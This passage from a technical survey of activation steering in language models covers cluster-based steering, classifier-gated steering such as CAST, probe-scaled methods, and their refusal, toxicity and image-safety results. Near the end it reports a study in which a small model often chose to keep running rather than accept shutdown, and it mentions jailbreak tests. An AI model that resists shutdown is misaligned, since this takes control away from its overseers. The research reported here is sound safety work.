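with both sums over all pairs i, j. This is a weighted average of the shifts between clusters. A shift counts for more if its source cluster is close to x and the pairing gives it a large share.

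In the four-cluster example, the sources are (0,0) and (4,0) and the targets are (0,2) and (6,0). Pairing (0,0) with (0,2) and (4,0) with (6,0) gives a total squared distance of 8, while the reverse pairing gives 56. With lambda = 4, more than 99% of each source cluster goes to its target in the first pairing, so the shifts are almost exactly (0,2) and (2,0).

Now take an activation at x = (1,0) and a squared bandwidth of 2. The squared distances to the sources are 1 and 9, so the kernel values are exp(−1/4) = 0.779 and exp(−9/4) = 0.105. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and

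shift = 0.88 · (0,2) + 0.12 · (2,0) = (0.24, 1.76)

With a very wide bandwidth, both weights approach one half and the shift approaches the global vector (1,1), while a very narrow bandwidth gives (0,2), as under hard assignment. The activations at (1.9,0) and (2.1,0) end up 0.45 apart with a squared bandwidth of 2, compared with 3.0 under hard assignment, but both are shifted by nearly the global vector.

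Pairing by distance also works in the case where IDEEA's pairing by direction fails. When the second target is at (4,−1), the squared distances sum to 4 + 1 for the correct pairing and 17 + 20 for the wrong one. With two equal clusters on each side, transport picks the wrong pairing only if the correct targets lie in the opposite order to their sources along the line that joins the sources.

### What the method drops from the theory

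For two Gaussian mixtures, optimal transport theory gives a more detailed formula than the one CHaRS uses. In that formula, each pair of clusters has its own affine map with its own matrix A, and the weights are the exact probabilities that x came from each Gaussian. The maps and the weights both require a full covariance matrix for each cluster. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each covariance matrix has about 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples.

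Abdullaev and colleagues therefore assume equal covariances within each matched pair, which reduces every affine map to a shift. They also replace the exact probabilities with the radial kernel. With these simplifications, the method uses transport theory mainly to pair the centroids.

On a refusal benchmark that was also used for the ablations, CHaRS had a somewhat larger effect than one added vector on all seven chat models. Giving every coordinate of every cluster its own variance, which restores part of the theory, made steering less effective on the one model tested, perhaps because there was too little data to estimate the variances. The transport pairing was not clearly necessary. When each approach used its best number of clusters, matching clusters to their nearest neighbours scored within one test prompt of transport, though it did much worse at the number that was best for transport.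 The effect showed no steady trend as the number of clusters, K, rose from 1 to 15. For at least two models, the main results use the K that scored best on the test prompts themselves, an advantage the single vector did not have.

### The low-rank variant

CHaRS can produce up to K² different shifts, but they all lie in a small subspace. Write ā and b̄ for the overall source and target means, and v̄ = b̄ − ā for the ordinary difference in means. Each shift v_ij = b_j − a_i then differs from v̄ by

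v_ij − v̄ = (b_j − b̄) − (a_i − ā)

The K vectors a_i − ā sum to zero when weighted by cluster size, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. The same holds for the K vectors b_j − b̄. Together, the two sets span at most 2K − 2 dimensions (28 with 15 clusters), however large the model is.

The low-rank variant, CHaRS-PCT, runs a principal component analysis on these deviations, which finds the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which the shifts vary most. It keeps the first L of them:

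x' = x + alpha · (v̄ + c₁(x) u₁ + … + c_L(x) u_L)

The coefficients c depend on x through the same kernel weights. Setting L = 0 gives single-vector steering, and L = 2K − 2 reproduces CHaRS exactly. In the four-cluster example, the deviations of (0,2) and (2,0) from (1,1) are (−1,1) and (1,−1), which lie on one line, so a single component is enough. A strictly one-to-one pairing needs at most K − 1 components.

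Dropping small components could filter out noise from centroids computed from few examples. But on the refusal benchmark, the effect did not change steadily with L, and some values of L did worse than the plain difference in means.

### Toxicity and image style

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues followed the setup of Rodríguez and colleagues. They steered every layer in turn and let each model continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to offensive text. A classifier judged the continuations. The table gives the percentage it marked as toxic:

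| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | CHaRS-PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

On Gemma, Linear-AcT and CHaRS differ by about one or two continuations in a thousand, which is within the variation between runs. The gains from CHaRS are clearer on the larger models, and a language model used as a second judge also ranked CHaRS ahead on all three models.

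Abdullaev and colleagues' results show slightly lower general ability with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT, although they state that there is no reduction. On Gemma, the MMLU score was 53.0% without steering, 51.8% with Linear-AcT and 50.7% with CHaRS. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, also rose more under CHaRS than under Linear-AcT on every model. On Llama, it rose from 9.17 to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and to 9.85 with CHaRS.

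Abdullaev and colleagues steered the image generator FLUX.1 towards a cyberpunk or a sketch style on 60 captions. In the cyberpunk test, CHaRS reached its highest style score at a strength of 0.8 and kept a stable match with the caption, whereas Linear-AcT needed more strength and lost some of the content. When 44 people compared paired images, they preferred CHaRS for sketch style in 78.9% of comparisons and for cyberpunk style in 54.3%, which is close to even. For faithfulness to the caption, they preferred it in 63.1% of sketch comparisons and 59.8% of cyberpunk comparisons. Faithfulness is meant loosely here, since stronger steering in one cyberpunk series turned the caption's horses into cars, and Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the high-level meaning.

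Neither experiment includes Mean-AcT, which only shifts activations by the difference in means. Since Mean-AcT had matched Linear-AcT on toxicity, beating Linear-AcT does not show that several vectors work better than one.

### Why the bandwidth matters most

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran the missing comparison on Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. He starts from an identity. Let D_i be the average shift of source cluster i under the pairing, and p_i the cluster's share of the examples. Then, for every valid pairing,

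sum of p_i D_i = difference in means

In the four-cluster example, the right pairing gives shifts of (0,2) and (2,0), and the wrong one gives (6,0) and (−4,2). A completely blurred pairing sends both sources to the overall target mean (3,1), which gives shifts of (3,1) and (−1,1). All three pairs of shifts average to (1,1), so the pairing can matter only for activations whose kernel weights differ from the cluster sizes. The bandwidth controls how much they differ.

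The CHaRS paper and its released code define the bandwidth differently. In the paper, sigma is the median of the squared distances from x to the centroids. The kernel divides each squared distance by the square of this median, so the weights depend on the units. At (1,0), the squared distances are 1 and 9, and taking their median as 5 gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. Multiplying all coordinates by ten makes the weights almost exactly equal. The code divides each squared distance by the median without squaring it, which gives 0.83 and 0.17 at any scale.

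Even the code's rule gives the clusters nearly equal weights on real activations. In its toxicity setting, the code computes four clusters from activations averaged over whole texts, then applies them to single tokens. The activations of single tokens lie far from all four centroids and at almost the same distance from each. For a typical token, the largest kernel value was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average push differed from the difference in means by at most 2.7% of its length. When Makarov steered one layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the single vector produced identical text for about half of the prompts.

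Makarov also ran the released code at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT. Before the run, he set equivalence margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The results of all eight tests, on two models at two strengths, fell within them. This is strong evidence that the two methods are equivalent on the 2B models, but Makarov did not test Llama 3 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, where CHaRS had its larger gains. His steering also raised Gemma's perplexity 3 to 17 times as much as published runs did, though on different text, so the setups may not match.

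A much narrower kernel does make a difference. Makarov fitted 32 clusters to individual tokens, used a nearly one-to-one pairing, and cut the bandwidth to a tenth of the code's value. At strength 3, the single vector removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. The narrow version left 39% less toxicity than the single vector on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. Its output was less fluent than the single vector's at the same strength, but more fluent when he raised the single vector's strength to reach the same toxicity. The advantage persisted after he compressed the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. The gain also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, and with one of them on Gemma.

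A narrow kernel needs a sharp pairing. With the code's default smoothing, the narrow kernel reduced the text to repeated fragments. The blurred example suggests why. It pushes the second cluster backwards, by (−1,1), when it should move by (2,0). A narrow kernel applies such errors in full, whereas wide weights average them out.

It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from treating tokens differently. As a control, Makarov built a nearly constant push from the same clusters by ignoring their sizes. On both models, this control left about 30% less toxicity than the difference in means. The narrow version clearly beat the control on Granite but not on Gemma, so part of the gain may come from a better single vector. Most of the largest clusters group together function words and other frequent words, and those with the longest shifts group together profanity, slurs and garbled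 strings. The clusters don't correspond to kinds of toxicity such as threats or insults.

### The damage to general ability

Abdullaev and colleagues also measured how steering against refusal affects five short tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Gemma 2 9B averaged 71.1 without steering, 51.4 with one added vector, 52.3 with CHaRS and 51.6 with the low-rank variant of CHaRS. CHaRS therefore recovered about one of the nearly twenty points lost with one added vector, and almost all of that gain came from a single test, MMLU.

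The other models lost less, but blending did not help them either. Over all seven, the average loss was 9.5 points with one vector and 9.6 with CHaRS, which did better on three models and worse on four. How the vector was applied mattered far more than whether it was a blend. Using the same vectors to remove a component from each activation, instead of adding one, kept the averages within about two points of the unsteered model, with or without clusters.

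CHaRS is almost as fast as adding one vector. On 100 ordinary prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B processed 5,487 tokens per second with CHaRS and 5,493 with one added vector.

One likely reason for the persistent damage is that CHaRS divides by the sum of the kernel weights, so the weights always add up to one, even for an activation far from every cluster. The kernel can change the direction of the push but cannot turn it off, so an exam question unrelated to refusal still receives a full push. So does an activation that is already at the target. In the example with squared bandwidth 2, an activation at the target (0,2) moves to about (0.04, 3.96), almost exactly where hard assignment would put it.

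## Steering only when a classifier fires

Choosing a vector by cluster changes how an activation moves, but nearly every input still gets a push. A gate decides whether to push at all. With a gate g in front of a single vector, steering becomes

h' = h + g(h) · alpha · v

where g(h) is 1 when the input seems to belong to the target class and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the model runs exactly as it would without steering.

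The gate controls when to steer, while alpha and v control how, and one can replace either part without changing the other. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a separate stage for each. A trained classifier first checks whether an input is about shutting the model down. If it is, a second step tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough.

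### Conditional activation steering

The best-known gated method is conditional activation steering (CAST). *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) developed it to make models refuse some kinds of prompt and answer the rest. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which produces the refusal as in ordinary steering, and a condition vector c, which helps recognise the prompts that should trigger the refusal.

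To find c for harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 of them, 90 in each of 45 categories of harm, and took an equal number of harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. They extracted v from 10,000 pairs of refusing and complying answers in the same way, rather than with a difference in means.

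While the model processes a new prompt, CAST compares the activation h with its projection onto c:

proj(h) = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

score = cosine similarity of h and proj(h)

The gate opens when the similarity score is above or below a threshold theta, depending on the model. It does not use a trained classifier.

As written, the score simplifies to the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it loses the sign. With c = (1,0), the activations (3,4) and (−3,4) both score 0.6, although their components along c have opposite signs. The released code also applies tanh to the projection, which makes little difference when the projection's coordinates are small.

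Three settings remain: the layer at which to read the condition, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. Lee and colleagues try the combinations on the training prompts and keep the one with the highest F1 score,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of firings that are correct and recall is the share of targets that the gate catches. They search only the first half of the layers. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search uses most of that time.

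The settings do not carry over between models. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048. For Zephyr, a 7B model, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 2 rose above 0.558.

The rule for Hermes opens the gate when the score is below 0.048, which means that the activation is almost at right angles to c. In 4,096 dimensions, more than 99% of randomly chosen directions are that close to a right angle. Real activations are not random, but a "below" rule may well open the gate for prompts unrelated to harm. Three of the seven models in the main experiment use such a rule.

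### Combining conditions

A gate can check several conditions and open if any of them holds, for example if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Each condition can have its own layer and threshold. But misfires add up, so five conditions that each misfire on 2% of harmless prompts could together misfire on up to 10%.

Reversing the comparison makes the gate open on exactly the prompts it used to skip. Lee and colleagues used this to confine a model to one subject, with rules such as "if the prompt is not about health, refuse". The rule also worked on four kinds of prompt absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. Confinement worked better for subjects that differ more from the others, so confining a model to hate speech was easier than to legal opinions. Rules that remove refusal for some subjects and add it for others tended to interfere with one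 another.

### A trained probe as the condition

The obvious alternative is a logistic-regression probe, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and opens the gate when p reaches a cut-off, usually 0.5. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to give high probabilities to labelled targets and low ones to everything else. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trains a probe of this form, without the constant, to predict whether a model will call a tool. Unlike CAST's score, a probe keeps the sign. With w = (1,0) and b = 0, it gives (3,4) a probability of 0.95 and (−3,4) one of 0.05.

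Both gates need examples of targets and non-targets, but they use the labels differently. CAST's principal component doesn't depend on the labels, which are used only to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. This leaves little room for overfitting, and Lee and colleagues found that more data soon stopped helping. But the method works only if the classes differ along the direction in which the data varies most.

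A probe learns its whole direction from the labels. As Braun points out, it optimises the classification over all the training activations, so it can find a distinction that accounts for little of the variation in them. But in a 7B model it has 4,096 weights to estimate, which makes overfitting easy. The probe therefore needs regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and the cut-off must be set using examples that were not used in training.

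### What the condition did to refusals

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and on 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused without steering, with the behaviour vector on every prompt, and with the condition:

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always | Harmless: CAST |
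|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

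On average, steering on every prompt raised the refusal rate from 44% to 93% for harmful prompts and from 2% to 85% for harmless ones. Steering only when the condition was met gave refusal rates of 84% for harmful prompts and 4% for harmless ones.

These are rates of refusal, not of firing. If the gate fires as often on prompts that the model would refuse anyway as on the others, one can work backwards:

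firing rate = (CAST − unsteered) / (always − unsteered)

For Hermes 2 Pro this gives 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones. For Zephyr it gives 83% and 7%.

Two features of the test favor the method. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca in both training and testing, so the gate could succeed by telling the two datasets apart. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that includes "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A model that complies with a harmful request can easily use one of these words, which inflates the refusal rates on harmful prompts with or without steering.

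### When targets are rare

The test set had nearly as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, and most real traffic does not. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are targets, and that a gate catches 95% of the targets and misfires on 2% of the rest:

| | Prompts | Gate fires |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 95 |
| Others | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

The gate's precision here is 32%, meaning two thirds of its firings are wrong, and its F1 score is 0.48. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, the same gate would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.96. The misfire rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the firings to be correct. With the rates estimated for Hermes 2 Pro, about 81 firings would be correct and 150 would be wrong.

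A threshold that maximises F1 on balanced data is therefore too permissive for rare targets, unless missing a target is much worse than steering a harmless prompt. If a probe trained on balanced data is well calibrated, dividing its odds by 99 corrects for there being 99 other prompts for every target. A prompt is then more likely than not to be a target only if the probe's original probability is above 0.99.

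Even so, the gate is a large improvement on steering everything. It leaves 9,702 of the 9,900 other prompts untouched.

### CAST as a baseline in later work

Researchers who tested CAST on other data have found more misfires. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared CAST with their own method on seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). CAST raised the average share of attacks refused from 48% to 81% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 67% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 2 9B.

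But on two sets of maths problems, CAST scored 0% with all three models. Without steering, Llama solved 45% of one set and 81% of the other. Sheng and colleagues attribute the failure to CAST's rules, which classified maths problems as malicious. With CAST, Llama still answered 90% of the safe questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless, compared with 92% without steering. Testing the gate only on questions like these would have made it look precise.

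The data used to set the threshold didn't include maths problems, and a "below" rule like the one for Hermes would explain why the gate opened for them. A different threshold, or maths problems among the harmless examples, might have prevented this. CAST's scores come from a competing method's evaluation, so they are better evidence of how badly CAST can fail than of how well it can perform when tuned.

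Misfires can also occur close to the targets. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 50 harmful prompts per model that the model had actually answered. Around each one they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 benign neighbours, half with the same sentence structure and half with the same alarming words. The table gives the percentage of benign neighbours refused, and the change in MMLU score in points:

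| Model | Refused: unsteered | Refused: always | Refused: CAST | MMLU: always | MMLU: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 | −20.8 | −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 36.8 | 8.6 | −21.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 52.2 | 29.2 | −6.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 71.6 | 23.2 | −17.2 | −0.5 |

The condition prevented between about half and four fifths of the extra refusals. Llama still refused 29% of the benign neighbours, but its MMLU score barely changed because exam questions rarely resemble requests for weapons. CAST misfired mostly on shared sentence structure in Llama and mostly on shared words in Gemma. It also refused fewer of the harmful prompts than constant steering did, 59% to 83% compared with 87% to 96%.

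Toxicity was hard to detect. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) followed the original procedure on three models and obtained F1 scores of 70% to 73%, compared with the 67% that a gate that always fires would score on balanced classes. In use, the gate often failed to open, particularly on Gemma 2 2B, where gated steering reduced toxicity only a little but did not harm general ability.

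Other behaviours have no clear class of target prompts. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The table shows the TruthfulQA score and two measures of ability, averaged over the steering tasks:

| Method | TruthfulQA | School maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
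| CAA | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 41.8 | 40.5 |

CAST had well under half of CAA's effect on truthfulness but still lowered maths accuracy by 33 points, so the gate must have opened on a large share of the maths problems. Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that maximised the target behaviour, regardless of its effect on other abilities. Weaker steering would have harmed those abilities less with either method.

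### Gating by distance from the training data

A linear probe divides activation space into two unbounded halves, so an activation unlike anything in the training data still falls on one side, and the probe may assign it a probability close to 1. A gate based on distance, by contrast, opens only near the known targets.

Distance should take the shape of the target class into account. The squared Mahalanobis distance does this:

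D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

Here m is the mean of the target activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Distance counts for less in directions where the targets vary more. Suppose the targets are centred at (0,0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then (3,0) has D² = 1 and (0,3) has D² = 9, although both are 3 units from the centre. About 95% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies within D² = 6, so a gate with that limit opens for (3,0) but not for (0,3). It also stays shut for (300,0), where a probe that fires whenever the first coordinate is large would fire with very high confidence.

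In Conditioned Activation Transport, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use this gate to prevent image generators from producing unsafe pictures. The gate opens when D² is within, for example, the 95th percentile of its values for the unsafe training examples. They have fewer examples than dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse until they add a constant to its diagonal. When the gate opens, they don't add a steering vector but pass the activation through a small neural network trained to turn unsafe activations into safe ones. One version of the training also penalises any change to activations that are already safe.

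Chrabąszcz and colleagues check the gate at every steered layer and every generation step. They argue that CAST's check in the early layers misses unsafe content that emerges only in deeper layers. But earlier steering then shifts the activations that the later gates check, as it does with IDEEA's clusters.

They compared the distance gate with a box gate, which opens when each coordinate lies within the range of the unsafe examples. The training data were pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. They held out a tenth of the 2,300 pairs for testing. For the image generator Infinity, each cell gives the percentage of unsafe images, followed by the CLIP score, which measures how well images match ordinary harmless captions:

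| Steering function | No gate | Box gate | Distance gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added vector | 12.2 / 0.32 | 21.3 / 0.31 | 13.5 / 0.32 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.0 / 0.07 | 13.5 / 0.25 | 2.6 / 0.16 |
| Network, no penalty | 2.6 / 0.08 | 22.6 / 0.27 | 11.3 / 0.25 |
| Network with penalty | 2.2 / 0.18 | 4.8 / 0.32 | 10.0 / 0.30 |

Without steering, the figures were 31.7% and 0.33. Each cell uses its own best steering strength, so the differences do not come from the gates alone. The gates helped most where ungated steering ruined the images. Adding a single vector did little damage even without a gate, and gating it only let more unsafe images through.

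The box gate is less safe with Linear-AcT, and the results suggest that the box is too tight. With thousands of coordinates, an unsafe activation can easily fall outside the range in at least one of them, so the gate stays closed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead attribute the weaker safety to a box that is too loose. But a loose box would open too often, which would keep unsafe images rare and harm ordinary ones, the opposite of what the results show.

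On Infinity, the box gate gave the best overall result, with 4.8% unsafe images at almost the original quality. On Z-Image, the other generator, the best result came from the network with the penalty and no gate. It reduced unsafe images from 33.9% to 7.0% and lowered the CLIP score only from 0.35 to 0.33, so the penalty largely substituted for a gate.

The distance gate seems to have rarely opened on Z-Image. With all five steering functions, 34.8% of images were unsafe, slightly more than without steering. A likely reason is that the same few examples determined both the covariance and the distance limit. With more dimensions than examples, those examples look much closer to the centre than new ones do. Measuring the percentile on held-out unsafe prompts would reveal this. A distance gate also fails differently from a probe, because it leaves unfamiliar harmless prompts alone but misses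 new kinds of attack.

### Checking the prompt or every token

CAST checks its condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and then steers either every token of the answer or none. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the released CAST code as a baseline, also checks only once because this saves computation. A single check suits refusal, where the prompt usually contains all the evidence. It suits toxicity less well, since a harmless prompt can lead to an offensive continuation after the check is over. The gate also cannot correct a misfire once the answer has begun.

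Checking during generation solves both problems. *GAPS* (2026) checks each coordinate of the activation separately at every step. It considers only coordinates that separate the wanted from the unwanted behaviour, and steers one only when its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour.

Checking more often also gives the gate more chances to misfire. If a gate misfires independently on 0.1% of tokens, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of at least one misfire. Each misfire directly affects only one token, but later tokens depend on that token.

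Timing is also hard to get right. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to reduce redundant doubt, and uses a probe to suspend steering when a useful check may be starting. It reads the probe at intervals and stops steering for four intervals each time the probe fires. During that pause, a whole run of doubt can continue, most of it redundant. To test whether the probe picks the right moments, *VERS* compares it with pauses of the same length that start at random. This comparison separates the value of the gate from the effect of steering less, and the CAST experiments don't include one like it.

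### Thresholds under changing inputs

Steering can also affect the classifier that triggers it. In *VERS*, the probe fired at 10% of the checks on unsteered text and at 12.1% during steering. This shift is small, but a probe that reads steered activations always receives inputs unlike its training data.

New kinds of prompt cause larger shifts in a probe's scores. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random target above a random non-target. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AUROC measures only the order of the scores, and that a threshold chosen on familiar data is not comparable with one for unfamiliar data. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of text, the AUROC stays the same, but the gate can start to fire on everything. A gate therefore needs testing at its actual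 threshold, on prompts like those it will receive in use. The test should include harmless subjects far from the targets, such as maths, and harmless subjects close to them, like those in *PatchBench*.

### Side effects on the inputs that are steered

The average side effect of gated steering is roughly

share of inputs steered × damage to each steered input

and a gate reduces only the first factor. Steering against refusal cost Gemma 2 9B nearly 20 points on the ability tests of Abdullaev and colleagues. A gate that misfired on a random 2% of the questions would cut the average loss to about 0.4 points. On the questions where it misfired, the model would still do as badly as before.

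The same problem arises when the classifier fires correctly. It hardly matters for refusal, because a model that declines a request does not need to reason well about it. But a model steered towards truthfulness, or away from flattery, still has to answer the prompts that trigger the gate competently. The gate applies steering at full strength to those prompts, however far the score exceeds the threshold.

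## Letting a classifier set the strength

A steering method can use a linear probe's score to set how strongly to steer, not only whether to steer. In toxicity tests, scaling the strength this way reduced toxic text more than a constant strength did under the same limits on capability loss. The methods' developers ran most of these tests.

### The smallest edit that moves a probe's score

Suppose a probe gives an activation h the score w · h + b, and we want to bring that score to a target t. Any edit splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along w changes the score, so the shortest edit has the form c w. Adding c w raises the score by c |w|², and solving for c gives

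edit = (t − w · h − b) w / |w|²

Take w = (3,4), b = 0, h = (2,1) and t = 0. The score is 10 and |w|² is 25, so the edit is −0.4 · (3,4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The activation moves to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. For h = (1,0), which scores 3, the edit is only (−0.36, −0.48). Every edit is parallel to w, but only as large as needed to bring the score to t. This addresses the objection by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose that a fixed push ignores how much of the behaviour is already there.

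As written, the formula also raises activations to the target if they start below it. Activation capping avoids this by editing only activations whose scores fall outside a normal range, moving each to the nearest limit. If normal scores run from −5 to 5, capping shifts (2,1) by (−0.6, −0.8), which brings its score to 5, and leaves (1,0) unchanged. With limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary text, capping would still edit 2% of ordinary tokens, though a token just outside the range would hardly move.

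Reaching the target score does not guarantee that the behaviour changes. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate to produce the behaviour. In the example, the edit lowers that coordinate from 2 to 0.8, so 40% of the signal remains when the probe's score is zero.

Probes can easily use coordinates that have no effect on the behaviour. If activations vary equally in every direction, the best linear classifier points along the difference in means. Otherwise, it gives more weight to directions with little variation, which helps it tell the classes apart but doesn't necessarily help change the model's behaviour. This may be why Li and colleagues got better steering from the difference in means than from their probes' directions.

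*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a case in which models that had committed to a line of reasoning no longer responded to steering, although their activations still encoded uncertainty. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a smaller gap between probing and steering in three models that had to recognise questions they couldn't answer. Probes carried from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC, while steering vectors carried over in the same way kept only 30% to 79% of their effect.

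### MERA: steering on a predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, apply the smallest edit to wrong answers in general instead of a single concept. Their method, MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), needs questions with known answers. The error on a question is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of the answers allowed. A linear probe learns to predict this error from the activation, and MERA then keeps the prediction at or below a limit t:

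edit = 0, if w · h ≤ t

edit = (t − w · h) w / |w|², if w · h > t

The paper also writes the strength as a single expression, max(0, (t − w · h) / |w|²), but the max should be a min. As printed, the formula leaves activations with a high predicted error unchanged and raises the predicted error of the others. If the probe is logistic, t is a probability, and the limit on w · h becomes ln(t / (1 − t)).

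Since moving the prediction may not move the real error, Hedström and colleagues choose t by its effect on the model's actual answers. They try K candidate limits on N calibration questions that the probe has not seen. A limit qualifies only if it raises accuracy by more than

√(ln(2K / δ) / (2N))

where δ is the accepted risk of a false success, set to 0.01. MERA uses the best limit that qualifies. If none does, it leaves the model unsteered for the whole task.

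This caution means MERA will miss many small but real gains. With ten candidates and 1,000 questions, accuracy must rise by 6.2 points before MERA steers at all, and with 250 questions it must rise by 12.3 points. Even these margins look too small. They come from Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, but steering can change the result on a single question by −1, 0 or 1, and the inequality requires twice the margin for that range. The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the calibration set, and doesn't extend to other abilities.

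Hedström and colleagues report that MERA improved on existing steering methods across several datasets and model families without making answers worse. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) accepts these gains but regards MERA as a method for tasks with known answers, not for open-ended text. However, MERA also reduced toxicity in open-ended text in the tests reported in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, by about half on two Qwen models and three quarters on Gemma 2 2B.

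### Checking the answer itself

MERA checks real behaviour only on average and in advance, while the guarded study of shutdown responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B checks it on every input. In the study's test scenarios, the model chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. If the classifier fires and the model's answer is KEEP, the procedure tries its five strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length, until one changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability to other tokens.

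In this test, a correct detection rarely led to a successful push. The classifier caught 84 held-out prompts on which the model preferred KEEP, and the procedure switched the answer to STOP on two of them. The share of shutdown prompts answered with STOP rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. No decision changed on unrelated tasks, but none could have, because the rule accepts only a switch from KEEP to STOP and those tasks have neither answer. The test was small and used a very small model with a single steering direction.

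### DSAS: a dial in front of any steering method

If the best direction for reading a behaviour is not the best one for changing it, a method can use the probe for the strength alone and take the direction from elsewhere. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) does this for any steering function T:

h' = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

Here g(h) is the probability that a logistic-regression probe gives to the unwanted behaviour.

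When T adds a vector, the formula is h' = h + g(h) alpha v, as with a binary gate, except that g can take any value between 0 and 1. Probe scores of −2, 0 and 2 give 12%, 50% and 88% of the full strength.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* offers some independent support for this division of labour. It steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. It compared a difference-in-means vector gated by a probe with the same vector applied to every input, at a strength that had equal side effects. On questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, the gated vector raised abstention by 29 points on Llama, 25 on Qwen and 17 on Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for the ungated vector.

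DSAS needs three sets of examples, and its developers use only 32 sentences for each. The source set contains the unwanted behaviour, the target set contains its replacement, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. The steering function is trained on the source and target sets, and the probe on the source and control sets. For toxicity, ordinary polite text can be both target and control. If the target is a refusal phrase, the control set needs to be separate, because otherwise the probe's training data would include no ordinary text.

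To avoid overfitting, DSAS averages each sentence's activations, reduces them to five principal components, and fits a logistic regression at every layer. While the model runs, DSAS applies the regression to individual tokens. Toxic and non-toxic tokens lie further apart than the sentence averages do (2.84 times as far on Gemma 2 2B), so the method works best at strengths above 1.

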